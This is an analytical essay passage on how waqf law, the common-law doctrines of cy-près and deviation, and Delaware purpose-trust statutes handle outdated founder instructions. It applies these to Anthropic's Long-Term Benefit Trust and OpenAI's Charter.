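The maxim had limits. All four schools of Sunni law struck out conditions that contradicted the nature of a waqf, such as a right to take the property back. The Malikis refused to let a founder put payments to relatives ahead of repairs. In the thirteenth century Ibn al-Salah, a Shafi'i jurist, considered a waqf house whose founder had forbidden leases of more than a year. The house had collapsed, and only a two-year lease would pay for rebuilding it. He allowed the longer lease because obeying the founder would have left the waqf with nothing. Exceptions like this rescued waqfs that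 were about to fail, but they did little for those that were solvent and lawful yet no longer useful.

### Kuran's argument that waqfs were too rigid

Kuran thinks there were many such waqfs, and that they help to explain why the Middle East fell behind Europe. He accepts that founders could respond to new needs, because each was free to choose a service. The difficulty came later, when trustees had to keep providing that service.

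1. The purpose was fixed. A waqf for the victims of one flood could go on to help the victims of the next, but it could not pay for a dam that would prevent floods.
2. The means were often fixed too. If the founder had written that a farm should grow cabbages, the trustee could not plant apple trees.
3. Waqfs could not combine their money unless their founders had allowed it, so they missed the savings of working on a larger scale.
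4. When a deed was silent, the trustee had to presume that the founder would have refused a change, and the judge had a duty to block changes that the trustee tried to slip through.
5. Property seldom left the system, so a large stock of capital went on serving the needs of earlier generations.

Outdated instructions did little harm while the economy changed slowly. Kuran argues that the harm became large in the nineteenth century, and his best example is city services. Waqfs had paid for conduits that carried water to public fountains. By mid-century, residents who knew Europe wanted water piped to their houses, along with sewers, street lighting and fire protection like those in the richer districts of London and Paris. A network of pipes needs one body to plan it and raise the money, which separate endowments could not easily do. Istanbul's first modern municipality began work in 1856,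 and one in Tunis followed two years later. Both were meant to have the power to tax residents and set their own budgets.

Rigidity was only one of the reasons waqfs lost their role to municipalities. Kuran himself notes that Western governments promoted municipalities to gain control over cities, and disliked waqfs because they kept Western citizens from acquiring desirable property. Abdur-Rashid, in *Financing Kindness as a Society*, blames the decline of waqfs on colonial powers and on Muslim reformers who wanted to copy Europe.

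Kuran also has weaker evidence about individual waqfs than about cities. The flood fund, the cabbage farm and the inn on an abandoned trade route are hypothetical. The refusal to hire a money changer in Jerusalem in 1789 is real, but Hurrem's second deed seems to have provided for a money changer. He goes too far when he suggests that a trustee could not cut salaries to pay for repairs the founder had forgotten to provide for. Jurists put repairs ahead of every other expense. His argument is strongest about a waqf's purposes, which trustees had the least power to change.

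### The ten stipulations

Founders knew that circumstances would change, and later Hanafi jurists listed ten powers that a founder could keep. Murat Çizakça describes them in a book chapter republished as IslamicMarkets' *The Ten Conditions of Waqf*. They come in five pairs. A founder could increase or reduce a beneficiary's share, add or remove beneficiaries, pay some people first and make others wait, change the conditions or the purpose, and sell or exchange the property. The power to change the conditions or the purpose was the widest, since a founder could use it to turn a charitable waqf into a family one.

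These powers did not always help the public. Iskender Pasha, who governed Egypt from 1556 to 1559, founded a religious complex there. After his death, two-thirds of any surplus was to go back into the foundation and one-third to his heirs. A later change reversed the shares, giving the heirs two-thirds.

The ten stipulations only partly answer Kuran. Most were powers of the founder, so they were of little use two centuries later unless the deed passed them on. Many Ottoman deeds did give the trustee a standard list of permitted changes, but Kuran points out that the trustee could normally make only one set of changes, after which the new rules were as fixed as the old ones. Founders could also change a beneficiary's share only once, unless they had reserved the right to do it repeatedly.

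Rulers sometimes took a share of these powers. The Ottoman legal code for Egypt let the ruler and his agents decide which beneficiaries a waqf should pay first, according to IslamicMarkets' *Egyptian Waqfs Under the Ottomans*. This made waqfs more adaptable, but it served the state's priorities instead of the founder's.

### When could a waqf exchange its property?

The schools disagreed most about exchanges of property (istibdal). The Shafi'is feared that people would use exchanges to destroy waqfs, and forbade selling even a ruined mosque because somebody might restore it one day. The Malikis prohibited nearly all exchanges of land and buildings, but let a waqf replace movable goods that had become useless. The Hanafis were the most permissive, though they disagreed among themselves, as Çizakça's summary shows.

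| Situation | Hanafi opinions |
|---|---|
| The founder reserved the power to exchange | Abu Yusuf and the majority accepted this. Al-Shaybani, an eighth-century jurist, ignored the condition but upheld the waqf. Others rejected both. |
| The deed is silent, and the property earns nothing or less than it costs | Nearly all allowed an exchange if the judge found that it would help the waqf. |
| The deed is silent, and the property still earns money but another would earn more | Abu Yusuf allowed an exchange with the judge's permission. The jurist Hilal and others forbade it because it could lead to corruption. |
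| The founder prohibited any exchange | Abu Yusuf and his followers let the judge override the founder if this would help the waqf. Others let nobody do so. |

In 1544–45 the Ottomans added a requirement that the sultan approve any exchange the founder had not provided for. Their code for Egypt also threatened severe punishment for people who dealt in exchanges. Cases like that of Jamal al-Din in Cairo explain why they were suspicious. Dar al-Ifta's *Substituting an endowment*, a ruling from Egypt's official authority on religious law, still treats the trustworthiness of administrators as the main issue. It would let a court approve an exchange that benefits the endowment if the court can stop administrators from squandering the proceeds.

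Exchanges could make a waqf much richer. Suppose a founder endowed fields on the edge of a town, and the town then grew around them. The trustee could exchange the fields for a much larger area outside the new edge, which would increase the waqf's income. The endowment for Mecca and Medina in Algiers grew partly through exchanges on favorable terms.

Such cases have persuaded many historians that waqfs were never as frozen as their name implies. Moumtaz (2021), in *Calling All Waqf Haters*, writes that scholars have debunked the idea of the waqf as an obstacle to the free market, and quotes the historian Randi Deguilhem's remark that endowed properties "often changed hands". They are right that the property could change, but exchanging it left the waqf's purpose the same. The trustee of the imaginary inn could swap a poor shop for a profitable one, but he would still have to spend the income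 on an inn without guests.

The same is true of leases. In sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, trustees leased out unproductive property at low rents for long periods so that tenants would improve it. Long leases also got burned shops in Istanbul rebuilt. These leases put land and buildings to better use, which answers the second step of Kuran's argument but not the first.

A recent case from Jordan shows how an exchange can deal with an unsuitable site. A mosque in Amman stands on the roof of a fuel station, above the tanks, and the authorities would not renew the station's licence. One man's heirs asked to give another plot in exchange for the roof. A waqf board passed a resolution on their request in March 2025, and the country's Iftaa' Board, which rules on questions of religious law, had to consider whether the exchange was allowed. The mosque's purpose, providing a place to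 pray, is still useful, so a new site would solve the problem.

### Reading a deed by its purpose

Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in Damascus in 1328, went further than Abu Yusuf. He rejected the maxim if it meant that people had to obey a founder as they obeyed scripture. He wrote that treating anyone's words that way was unbelief, because no one after the Prophet deserved obedience in everything. His student Ibn al-Qayyim said the kindest interpretation of the maxim was that jurists should read a deed as they read scripture, for example by letting a specific phrase limit a general one. Under this interpretation, the maxim did not make every instruction binding.

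Ibn Taymiyya also held that a founder's conditions could be replaced by something more beneficial as times changed. IslamQA's *Is it permissible to move books that have been donated*, a modern ruling that accepts his view, quotes his example of a waqf for scholars of religious law. Its income could go to the troops if the community came to need an army more.

Supporters of letting trustees change a founder's conditions argue that a founder endows property to do good, so doing more good with it honours the founder. The twentieth-century jurist Ibn Uthaymin compared a waqf to a vow. A man told Muhammad that he had vowed to pray in Jerusalem, and Muhammad told him that he could pray in Mecca instead. Ibn Uthaymin reasoned that if someone could replace a vow with something better, a trustee could do the same with a founder's condition, unless the waqf was for a particular person, whose rights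 nobody could take away. IslamOnline's *relocating waqf endowments property to another site* recounts that the caliph Umar ordered a mosque in Kufa, in Iraq, to be moved, which supporters of moving waqf property also cite. Opponents argue that the founder gave the money for one use and consented to no other.

Ibn Taymiyya's view is the best reply to Kuran in legal theory, because it allows the purpose itself to change. It would have let the trustee of an idle inn support a port. In practice its effect was limited, since jurists disagreed about it and Ottoman courts followed the Hanafi school. A trustee who relied on it could not be sure that the next judge would agree. Ibn Taymiyya's own example also shows the danger, since a ruler can nearly always say that the army needs the money more than the scholars do.

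Reading by purpose could also make the rules stricter. Al-Shaybani considered whether the trustee of a horse endowed for holy war could hire it out in peacetime to help pay for its feed. He said no, because the founder had wanted a spiritual reward and not a rental business. *Reflection of Maqāṣid al-Sharī'ah in the classical Fiqh al-Awqāf* (Abdullah, 2020) uses this case to argue that early jurists reasoned from the purposes of the law, partly because scripture contained so few explicit rules on waqfs. Two people who both read by purpose may therefore disagree about the horse, because one thinks its purpose is to support the army and the other thinks it is an act of devotion.

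### The dispute over cash waqfs

The biggest public argument about changing the rules took place in Istanbul between 1545 and 1548. Cash waqfs had spread since the late fifteenth century, and leading jurists had approved of them or kept quiet. Then Çivizade, the chief military judge of the Ottomans' European provinces, declared them invalid. *The Cash Waqfs Debate of 1545-1548* (Karataş 2010) reconstructs the argument that followed.

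Çivizade argued that cash waqfs rested on weak legal authority, and that trustees who did not understand the rules on lending would let in usury. Jurists allowed loans at a return if the lender used certain legal forms and kept to a fixed rate. Court records show that lenders constantly broke these rules, so Karataş thinks Çivizade's worry was justified. Sultan Süleyman agreed with Çivizade in 1545 and forbade judges to register new cash waqfs.

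The opposition was partly personal. Çivizade had been the empire's chief religious official and was the first person dismissed from that post. Bali Baba of Sofia, who defended cash waqfs, accused him of seeking revenge on his colleagues and said he had copies of cash waqf deeds that Çivizade had approved. Çivizade replied that he had not understood the harm at the time. Ebu's-Su'ud, the new chief religious official, supported cash waqfs and had signed a deed for one of his predecessors. Çivizade died in 1547, and the sultan lifted the ban the next year.

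The outcome shows that Ottoman law could adapt to what people wanted. Defenders of cash waqfs argued from usefulness rather than scripture, and won founders the freedom to endow money as well as land. But they did nothing to help trustees whose deeds had gone out of date, which was the problem Kuran complained about. Çizakça found that only a fifth of cash waqfs survived for more than a century, and blamed the fixed lending rates in their deeds.

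The dispute over cash waqfs also supports Kuran's argument that generations of creative rulings weakened respect for waqf law, which made it easier for governments to take waqf property later. By the 1540s many people depended on loans from cash waqfs, and many schools and mosques depended on the income. Yet one judge could persuade the sultan to ban new ones, because the practice had grown up without a settled legal basis. The Egyptian jurist al-Qarafi had seen part of the problem in the thirteenth century. He advised founders to keep their conditions few and light, because beneficiaries who broke a burdensome condition were taking money unlawfully.

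On balance, the replies to Kuran show that trustees had considerable freedom over property and some over management, but not that they could openly change a lawful purpose that had become wasteful. How much this inflexibility held back whole economies is much less certain, because nobody can count the changes that trustees never attempted.

### Why neither precise nor vague instructions are enough

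Kuran's cabbage farm illustrates the choice any founder faces between narrow and broad instructions. "Grow cabbages" is easy to check, and a trustee who plants tulips has plainly disobeyed. But if the price of cabbages collapses, the waqf becomes poor. "Earn an income from farming" allows apples, and "keep the land productive" allows a factory. Each wording survives more changes than the one before it, but also gives a dishonest or lazy trustee more excuses, since almost any use of land is productive in some sense.

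Precise instructions therefore tend to stay fixed as circumstances change, while vague ones let trustees drift from the founder's purpose. One deed can have both problems. The sultans' deeds in Istanbul held professors' wages steady for generations but did not control how the surplus was used, and the payrolls grew out of that surplus.

A founder can make the choice less severe by stating a broad purpose, giving precise instructions for the present, and naming someone who may revise them. Under Abu Yusuf's rule on exchanges, for example, the trustee could propose a better property and the judge decided. The common-law doctrine of cy-près gives courts a comparable power over a charity's purpose. Such arrangements work only if the person who approves changes is honest and independent, which the judges of Cairo often were not.

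### Testing Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's "long-term benefit". That purpose is far closer to "keep the land productive" than to "grow cabbages". Three hypothetical cases show how much it would settle.

In the first, tests suggest that Anthropic's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its safety researchers want to stop training for a year. Directors who agree can rely on the words "responsible" and "long-term", while those who disagree can argue that a pause would let less careful companies take the lead and lose Anthropic the revenue that pays for its safety research. They could quote Anthropic, which wrote in 2023 that effective safety research depended on building frontier models and that commercial success greatly helped to pay for them. The clause would permit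 a pause but not require one. A permanent halt would be harder to defend because the stated benefit includes developing AI, although the word "maintenance" might cover a company that only maintained its existing systems.

Suppose a more careful rival is ahead, and the safest course is for Anthropic to hand over its research and stop competing. The clause does not specify who should develop AI. A director could read it as a duty to see that AI turns out well, whoever builds it, or as a duty for Anthropic to build it responsibly. Waqf jurists would recognise a similar difference between endowing the comfort of travellers and endowing an inn.

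In the third case, the trustees come to believe that fighting malaria would do more for humanity than AI. Under the clause, they clearly could not treat fighting malaria as Anthropic's mission, because the stated benefit does not cover causes with no connection to AI. Kuran's flood fund was similarly unable to build a dam.

Anthropic's trust has the same purpose as the company, and its trustees must ensure that the company balances stockholders' interests with the public's. Trustees could replace directors either to force a pause or to prevent one and still be acting within that purpose, so a breach would be very difficult to prove in either case. A breach of Hurrem's deed was easier to detect, because her staff in Jerusalem could compare the soup in their bowls with the portion it specified.

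Anthropic's wording is unlikely to go out of date soon, but its weakness is that it leaves room for drift. The best evidence of a narrower intention is in the 2023 announcement, where Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events and long-range issues. Its examples were putting careful evaluation of future models for catastrophic risks, and security strong enough to resist nation states, ahead of being first to market. A trustee who reads the clause by its purpose should give these examples a lot of weight. But a later trustee could ignore them more easily than a term of the trust agreement, because they are in an announcement.

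### OpenAI's more specific promises

OpenAI's founding announcement in 2015 set the goal of advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its Charter, published in April 2018, stated the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter left out the phrase about financial return, roughly a year before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary.

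The Charter's most unusual promise deals with the second case above. If a project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Like an old waqf deed, this promise has begun to go out of date. It suits a race with one clear leader, but when several companies are close together and keep overtaking one another, it is hard to tell which project OpenAI should help. The Charter also names no outside judge of whether a rival is careful enough, so OpenAI can always say that no rival is.

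Even so, the promise is more useful than a general commitment to humanity, because anyone can ask OpenAI whether a particular rival meets the condition, and if not, why not. Anthropic's public benefit clause doesn't provide a basis for such a specific question.

The Charter was more flexible about publishing research. OpenAI said that it published most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. This was much like a waqf founder reserving the power to change a condition. Such a reservation is reasonable, since publishing the details of a dangerous system could do harm. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and the Charter gave outsiders no way to tell whether a decision not to publish was made for safety or for commercial advantage.

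Both companies would do better with a broad purpose and a few specific duties under it. One duty might be to delay the release of any model that fails a named safety test until an outside reviewer is satisfied. The tests would go out of date quickly, so the trustees should have to review them every year or two. An independent person should have to approve any change that weakens them.

Under Anthropic's original rules for changing its trust, the majority that stockholders needed to overrule the trustees rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that the stakes would become higher and that, with more experience, it would have less need to revise the design. The first reason is sound, but the second is doubtful, because a waqf usually needed more revision as it aged and the world moved away from what its founder had known. The trustees could also change the rules more easily by agreeing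 with the company's board. That makes the trust much less rigid than a waqf, but it also lets the trustees and the board they supervise rewrite the rules together without a judge.

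## How do common-law courts change an outdated charitable purpose?

A charitable trust can outlive its purpose, as a waqf could, but common-law judges can change the purpose itself, which Ottoman judges could not do. Under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a court can replace a failed purpose with one close to what the founder chose.

### The traditional test

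A court applying the traditional test has four questions to answer.

1. Did the founder create a valid charitable trust? If not, there is nothing to save, and the property usually goes back to the founder's heirs.
2. Has the purpose failed? Somebody must show that it is now illegal, impossible or impracticable, or that the trust has achieved it with money left over. According to LawShelf's *Modification of Charitable Trusts*, a better use for the money is not enough.
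3. Did the founder have a general charitable intent? The court has to decide whether the founder wanted to help a cause, of which this purpose was one example, or cared only about this exact project.
4. Is the proposed new purpose close to the old one?

Kuran imagines an inn on a trade route that caravans no longer use. In a common-law court, the trustee could easily prove that travellers had stopped coming. The founder's heirs might argue that he cared only about an inn in his own village, while the attorney general might reply that he wanted to shelter travellers. If the attorney general won, the court could approve an inn at the port, but probably not a school. If the heirs won, they would get the property.

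The third question is the hardest because few founders write down what they would want if their plan failed. English courts ask it only when a purpose fails before the charity receives the gift, since after that the heirs have permanently lost the property. American courts traditionally asked it whether the purpose failed before or after the gift.

### Ransom money and anti-slavery money

Thomas Betton, a London merchant who died in the 1720s, left his fortune to the Ironmongers' Company, one of the city's old trade guilds. Half of the income was to ransom British captives in Turkey and Barbary, the European name for the North African coast, where corsairs held captives in ports such as Algiers. A quarter was for Church of England charity schools in and around London, and a quarter for poor members of the company and their families.

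In 1816 a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers and forced its ruler to give up Christian slavery. The ransom money kept accumulating, and the attorney general took the company to court over what to do with it. The judges easily found that the purpose had failed, but no other purpose closely resembled ransoming captives. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, looked to the rest of the will for guidance. The gift to poor ironmongers benefited only one guild, whereas the ransom money could have helped any British captive. He therefore gave the money to charity schools and widened the area from London to all of England and Wales. The House of Lords agreed in 1844.

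A new purpose chosen to be "as near as possible" to the original can thus still be quite different from it. Helping schoolchildren in Wales has little in common with helping sailors in Algerian prisons, and Cottenham based his decision on the other provisions Betton happened to include in his will.

The leading American case is *Jackson v. Phillips*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1867. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 for books, speeches and other means of creating public sentiment that would end slavery, and $2,000 to help people who escaped it. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States, and Jackson's heirs asked for the money.

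Justice Horace Gray refused. He found that Jackson's underlying aim had been to help the people slavery oppressed, and that they still needed help after emancipation. The trustees had quarrelled over how to use the money. William Lloyd Garrison wanted to support freed people's education, while Wendell Phillips wanted to fund an anti-slavery newspaper that was now campaigning for Black men's right to vote. The court sent the larger sum to an organisation that worked with freed people in the South, and the smaller to poor Black residents in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped slavery.

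Jackson had also left money for a campaign to give women the vote and other legal rights. The court held that this gift was not charitable because its direct aim was to change the law, so cy-près did not apply and the gift failed. The distinction between this campaign and the anti-slavery fund is thin. Gray made it by treating the anti-slavery money as a gift for education and moral persuasion.

Both courts asked what the founder had intended, and both had to guess. Phillips had known and worked with Jackson, but only a few years after Jackson's death he and Garrison disagreed about what Jackson would have wanted. A judge two centuries later has much less evidence of a founder's wishes.

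### How statutes loosened the test

Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law of 2000 that most American states have since adopted in some form, changed two parts of the test. Maine followed it closely. The *Cy pres* section of the Maine Revised Statutes allows a court to act when a purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful". The word "wasteful" is new and covers a purpose that a trust can still carry out but that no longer needs so much money.

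The code also dropped the question of whether the founder had a general charitable intent. If the purpose fails, the trust survives and the heirs get nothing, so a court in effect presumes that every founder had a general charitable aim. Maine's judges may then choose a new purpose. The West Virginia Code's *Cy pres* section requires judges to choose one when a trustee or someone with a special interest asks, whether the founder's intention was general or specific.

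Founders can still opt out by naming a non-charitable recipient, such as a relative, to take the property if the charity fails. Under the Utah Code's *Cy pres* section, that instruction prevails over the court's power. The model code limits this exception to cases where the property returns to a living founder or the trust is less than 21 years old.

New wording has changed judges' habits less than one might expect. Courts still rely on the donor's specific intent, according to Magallanes's *Beyond Donor Intent*, which treats cy-près as a possible remedy for gifts that have become a burden.

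English statute went further than the American code. Parliament relaxed the test in 1960, and the current version is in the Charities Act 2011. A purpose can now be changed even if it is still possible to carry out, provided that other bodies adequately provide for it, the class of people or area it serves is no longer suitable, or it is no longer a "suitable and effective" use of the property. Whoever decides must weigh the spirit of the gift against current social and economic conditions. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can approve the change itself, so most charities never go to court. Trustees have a legal duty to seek a new purpose when the old one has failed.

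A case from the early 1970s shows the difference. In 1715 a Yorkshire landowner named Lepton left instructions to pay £3 a year from the income of some land to a Protestant minister and the rest to the poor. The land then earned about £5 a year, so the minister received more than half. By the 1960s the fund earned about £791 a year, and £3 was less than 0.5% of it. Paying £3 was still possible, but the court raised the minister's share to £100 because the old sum no longer fitted the spirit of the gift. The fixed wages of the professors at Süleyman's colleges had the same problem.

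### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow of Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left shares in a small oil company to the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that makes grants across the Bay Area. The money was to help the needy of Marin County and serve other charitable purposes there. The shares were then worth about $10 million. Four years later Shell bought the oil company, and by 1984 the trust held about $400 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, with poor neighbourhoods a few miles away across the bay.

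In January 1984 the foundation asked a court for permission to spend part of the income in the neighbouring counties. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a fortune and that spending all of it in Marin was inefficient. Marin's officials and charities objected, and the attorney general sided with them. After a trial of about six months, the judge ruled in August 1986 that the money must stay in Marin. He held that the trust's purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable, because the county could still use the income, and that cy-près does not allow a trustee to replace a founder's choice with a more effective one. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took it over. Part of the income went to institutions based in the county that work on wider problems, such as a research centre on ageing.

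The judge was right about the law, but it is much less clear whether he reached a good result. Buck explicitly chose her county, and if a court could overrule such a choice because a dollar would do more good elsewhere, it could overrule almost any local gift. But she made that choice when the sum was a fortieth of its later size.

The word "wasteful" in the Uniform Trust Code might not have changed the outcome. The law review article *Restricted Charitable Gifts* gives as an example of waste an endowment that has grown to earn far more than its purpose needs. But Buck's gift also covered any other charitable purpose in Marin, and those purposes could use almost any amount of money. The foundation would have had a better chance in England, where it could have argued that one rich county was no longer a suitable area.

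### Deviation and the Barnes Foundation

Under a separate doctrine called deviation, a court can release trustees from instructions on how to run a trust without changing its purpose. The trustees must usually show that circumstances the founder did not foresee would otherwise defeat or seriously impair the purpose. If a founder ordered trustees never to sell a farm, and the farm stopped earning the money a school needed, deviation would allow the sale. The school would still get the income, and the court would not have to ask whether the founder had a general charitable intent.

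The distinction is hard to apply when the founder cared about the means. In 1922 Albert Barnes set up a foundation in Merion, outside Philadelphia, that used his art collection, including works by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse, to teach people how to look at art. His deed required the pictures to stay exactly where they hung when he died, in 1951, and restricted the trustees' investments to safe bonds. Inflation and lawsuits used up the endowment. In 2002 the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia.

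Judge Stanley Ott approved the move in December 2004 as a deviation. He saw the purpose as education in art, and the building in Merion as one means of providing it. He concluded that selling other property would not raise enough money for the foundation to stay. The new gallery opened in 2012, with rooms that reproduce the old arrangement of the pictures.

Opponents had a serious argument that staying in Merion was impracticable partly because the people with money preferred the move. Three large charities had offered to help raise $150 million, but for a gallery in the city. Smaller sums might have kept the collection in Merion if donors had been willing to give them for that. In Cairo, too, Jamal al-Din had influenced the evidence for the exchanges he wanted. Ott's court had better safeguards than the Cairo judges did, since he heard witnesses in public over many days and some of the foundation's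 students argued against the trustees, but he could still choose only among the options in front of him.

Barnes's deed provided that, if the trust became impossible to run, the property should go to a purpose as close as possible to his own, in connection with an existing institution in or near Philadelphia. A founder who writes such a clause settles part of what a court would otherwise have to decide.

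The court upheld Buck's instruction about place, even though it directed hundreds of millions of dollars to people who mostly had no great need of them. Barnes's instruction about place was far more exact, but the court let his trustees depart from it. The difference was that Buck's trust was rich and Barnes's was nearly broke. Common-law courts will change a trust's terms more readily to save it from insolvency than to improve how it spends a large income. Ibn al-Salah's ruling on the collapsed house followed similar reasoning.

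### When the Crown chose the substitute

In *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), an English court considered the will of Elias de Pas, a Jewish Londoner who had left £1,200 for a yeshiva, an assembly for studying Jewish law. Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, held that the gift was unlawful because it promoted a religion other than Christianity. But he found that De Pas had a charitable intention, so his heirs could not have the money. The king was entitled to choose a new purpose, and he gave £1,000 to the Foundling Hospital in London to support a preacher and teach the children Christianity.

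The king had used prerogative cy-près, a power of the Crown that applied when a charitable gift was illegal or named no definite object. The Crown did not have to stay close to the founder's wishes. In *Jackson v. Phillips*, Gray distinguished this power from judicial cy-près, which binds the court to the founder's intention, and held that American courts have only the judicial kind.

American law has still come close to the English result. In 1887 Congress dissolved the corporation of the Mormon church because of its support for polygamy, and took much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1890 and ruled that the property should go to other charitable uses. Congress returned what remained over the next few years, after the church had given up polygamy. Cy-près protects a founder's purpose only while the court sympathises with it. If a government makes the purpose unlawful,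 a court can use the same doctrine that saves failed trusts to direct the property to uses that conflict with the founder's beliefs.

### Cy-près beside the waqf rules

The waqf default of giving the income to the poor was simple and hard to manipulate, since the heirs had no claim and nobody had to work out what a dead founder would have chosen. But it disregarded most of what the founder had wanted. Under the waqf rule, Jackson's $10,000 would have gone to the poor of any race instead of to freed people in the South.

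India's Waqf Act of 1995 combines the two approaches. When a purpose of a waqf no longer exists or has become impossible to achieve, the state's waqf board, a public supervisory body, can direct the income to a similar purpose, to the poor, or to the promotion of learning in the Muslim community. The board must first hear the people affected, and they can challenge its decision before a tribunal.

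| Rule | What may change | Who decides | What somebody must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional cy-près | The purpose | A court | The purpose has failed, and the founder had a general charitable intent |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 413 | The purpose | A court | The purpose is unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful |
| Charities Act 2011 (England and Wales) | The purpose | A court or the Charity Commission | The purpose has failed, or is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property |
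| Deviation | The means | A court | Unforeseen circumstances would defeat or impair the purpose |
| Exchange of waqf property (istibdal), Hanafi school | The property | A judge, and from the 1540s often the sultan too | The exchange would benefit the waqf |
| Waqf default | The purpose, but only to relief of the poor | The trustee, under the judge | The purpose has plainly failed |
| India's Waqf Act 1995 | The purpose | The state's waqf board | The object has ceased to exist or become impossible |

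Istibdal, the exchange of waqf property, corresponds to deviation rather than cy-près because it left the founder's purpose unchanged. Ibn Taymiyya went further than even the English statute and would have let a more beneficial purpose replace the founder's. By his reasoning, the Buck Trust's money could have been spent outside Marin County.

Schoenblum (1999), in *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf*, attributes the waqf's decline partly to rigid doctrine and partly to a lack of adequate courts. He compares waqfs mainly with trusts that manage family wealth, so his paper doesn't settle how charitable waqfs compare with charitable trusts, but his point about courts applies to both. The phrase "general charitable intent" is no clearer than anything in Hanafi law. It became workable because courts published their reasons and later judges followed them. A trustee in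 1980 could look up what had happened to Betton's money, which gave him a certainty that waqf trustees lacked.

### Is cy-près too slow and too rare?

Critics of cy-près complain of the "dead hand", founders' control over property long after their death. The money may sit idle for decades before a court acts, and Betton's case ended 28 years after the bombardment of Algiers. The Buck and Barnes cases each took more than two years from petition to ruling, and the lawyers' fees came partly out of charitable money. A small charity cannot afford such a case, so its trustees may go on funding something useless or quietly ignore the terms.

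Defenders reply that the difficulty is deliberate. Trustees can always think of a better use for money, and people would be less willing to give if trustees could act on every such idea. An expensive public hearing also brings out an opponent. *In re Estate of du Pont* (Allen, 1994) records that the state's attorney general opposed the petition of a Delaware hospital that claimed the spending allowed by Eugene du Pont's will was no longer practicable and proposed its own plan. No such opponent appeared when a Cairo judge approved Jamal al-Din's exchanges.

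Lawmakers have created cheaper ways to change the restrictions on small charitable funds. A 2006 model law, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets a charity change the restriction on a small, old fund without going to court, after notifying the attorney general. The model text sets the limits at less than $25,000 in value and more than twenty years in age. Many community foundations also reserve the power to drop a donor's restriction that has become unnecessary or impossible to fulfill, the same technique that waqf founders used in the ten stipulations.

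As with waqfs, nobody can count the changes that trustees never sought, so it is unknown how much harm the remaining difficulty of changing a purpose does. But the English system suggests that the worst delays are avoidable, because a regulator that can approve new purposes, with a right of appeal, is quicker than a court and independent of the trustees.

### May a purpose trust last for ever?

Anthropic's LTBT is a non-charitable purpose trust, so the rules on how long it may last and how its purpose may change differ from those for charitable trusts. At common law, a non-charitable trust with no identifiable beneficiary was invalid, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). The Uniform Trust Code allows such trusts but limits their enforcement to 21 years.

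Delaware allows them without that limit, and people use them to maintain gun collections, to look after cryogenically frozen bodies and, increasingly, to control businesses. Under the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*, a trust may hold personal property, meaning anything other than land and buildings, for ever. Most non-charitable trusts can keep land for only 110 years, after which the trustee must distribute it. Shares in a company count as personal property even if the company owns land, so the LTBT can keep its Class T share for as long as the share exists.

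Classical waqf law, by contrast, preferred land to movable property. A share in a technology company is more like the horses and books that jurists allowed as exceptions than like land such as a village in Palestine, because companies fail, merge and reorganise far more often than land disappears.

### Does cy-près reach Anthropic's trust?

Delaware's cy-près statute covers non-charitable purpose trusts as well as charities. The original version, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 248*, applied when a charitable purpose became indefinite, impossible or impractical. The present version, the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), lets the Court of Chancery, the state's court for trusts and companies, act only if the purpose has become unlawful under the state or federal constitution or the trust would no longer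 serve any purpose. The court must then redirect the property in line with the founder's specific or general aims, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

Another section, the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, forbids courts from changing a trust's purposes on any other ground, and declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of disposition". That policy resembles the Muslim jurists' maxim about founders' stipulations. Under these rules, Betton's trust for captives and Jackson's anti-slavery fund would probably still qualify for a new purpose, but a merely wasteful trust would not.

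This would do little for the LTBT, as three situations show. If the trustees came to believe that a rival was developing AI more responsibly, the trust would still have a purpose, and the court could not change it. If Congress banned the training of new frontier models, the purpose would probably survive, because the ban would be a statute and not a constitutional rule, and Anthropic could still maintain its existing models. If Anthropic went bankrupt and closed, the trust would have nothing left to do, and the court could then redirect its property. But that property is one share, with no economic rights, in a company that would no longer exist. The court would have nothing of value to redirect, whereas Jackson's trustees had $12,000.

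Deviation is more likely to be useful. Delaware courts have a general power to let trustees depart from a trust's terms on holding, exchanging or managing property, though founders' freedom to set those terms limits this power. For example, if Anthropic reorganised under a new parent company and the trust agreement forbade the trustees to part with the Class T share, a court might let them exchange it for an equivalent share in the parent, which would be much like istibdal.

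The easiest way to change the purpose may be to do it without a court. Under the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), a trust's founder, its serving fiduciaries (the trustees and others who owe it a duty of loyalty) and its beneficiaries can together change any term in writing, even if the change defeats a material purpose of the trust. The trust agreement can rule this out. It was unclear how the rule worked for a trust with no beneficiaries until August 2025, when the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* settled the matter for both existing and new trusts. Nobody has to consent in place of the missing beneficiaries, but if the trust has an enforcer, a person responsible for making trustees keep to its terms, the enforcer must agree. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists no changes to these rules.

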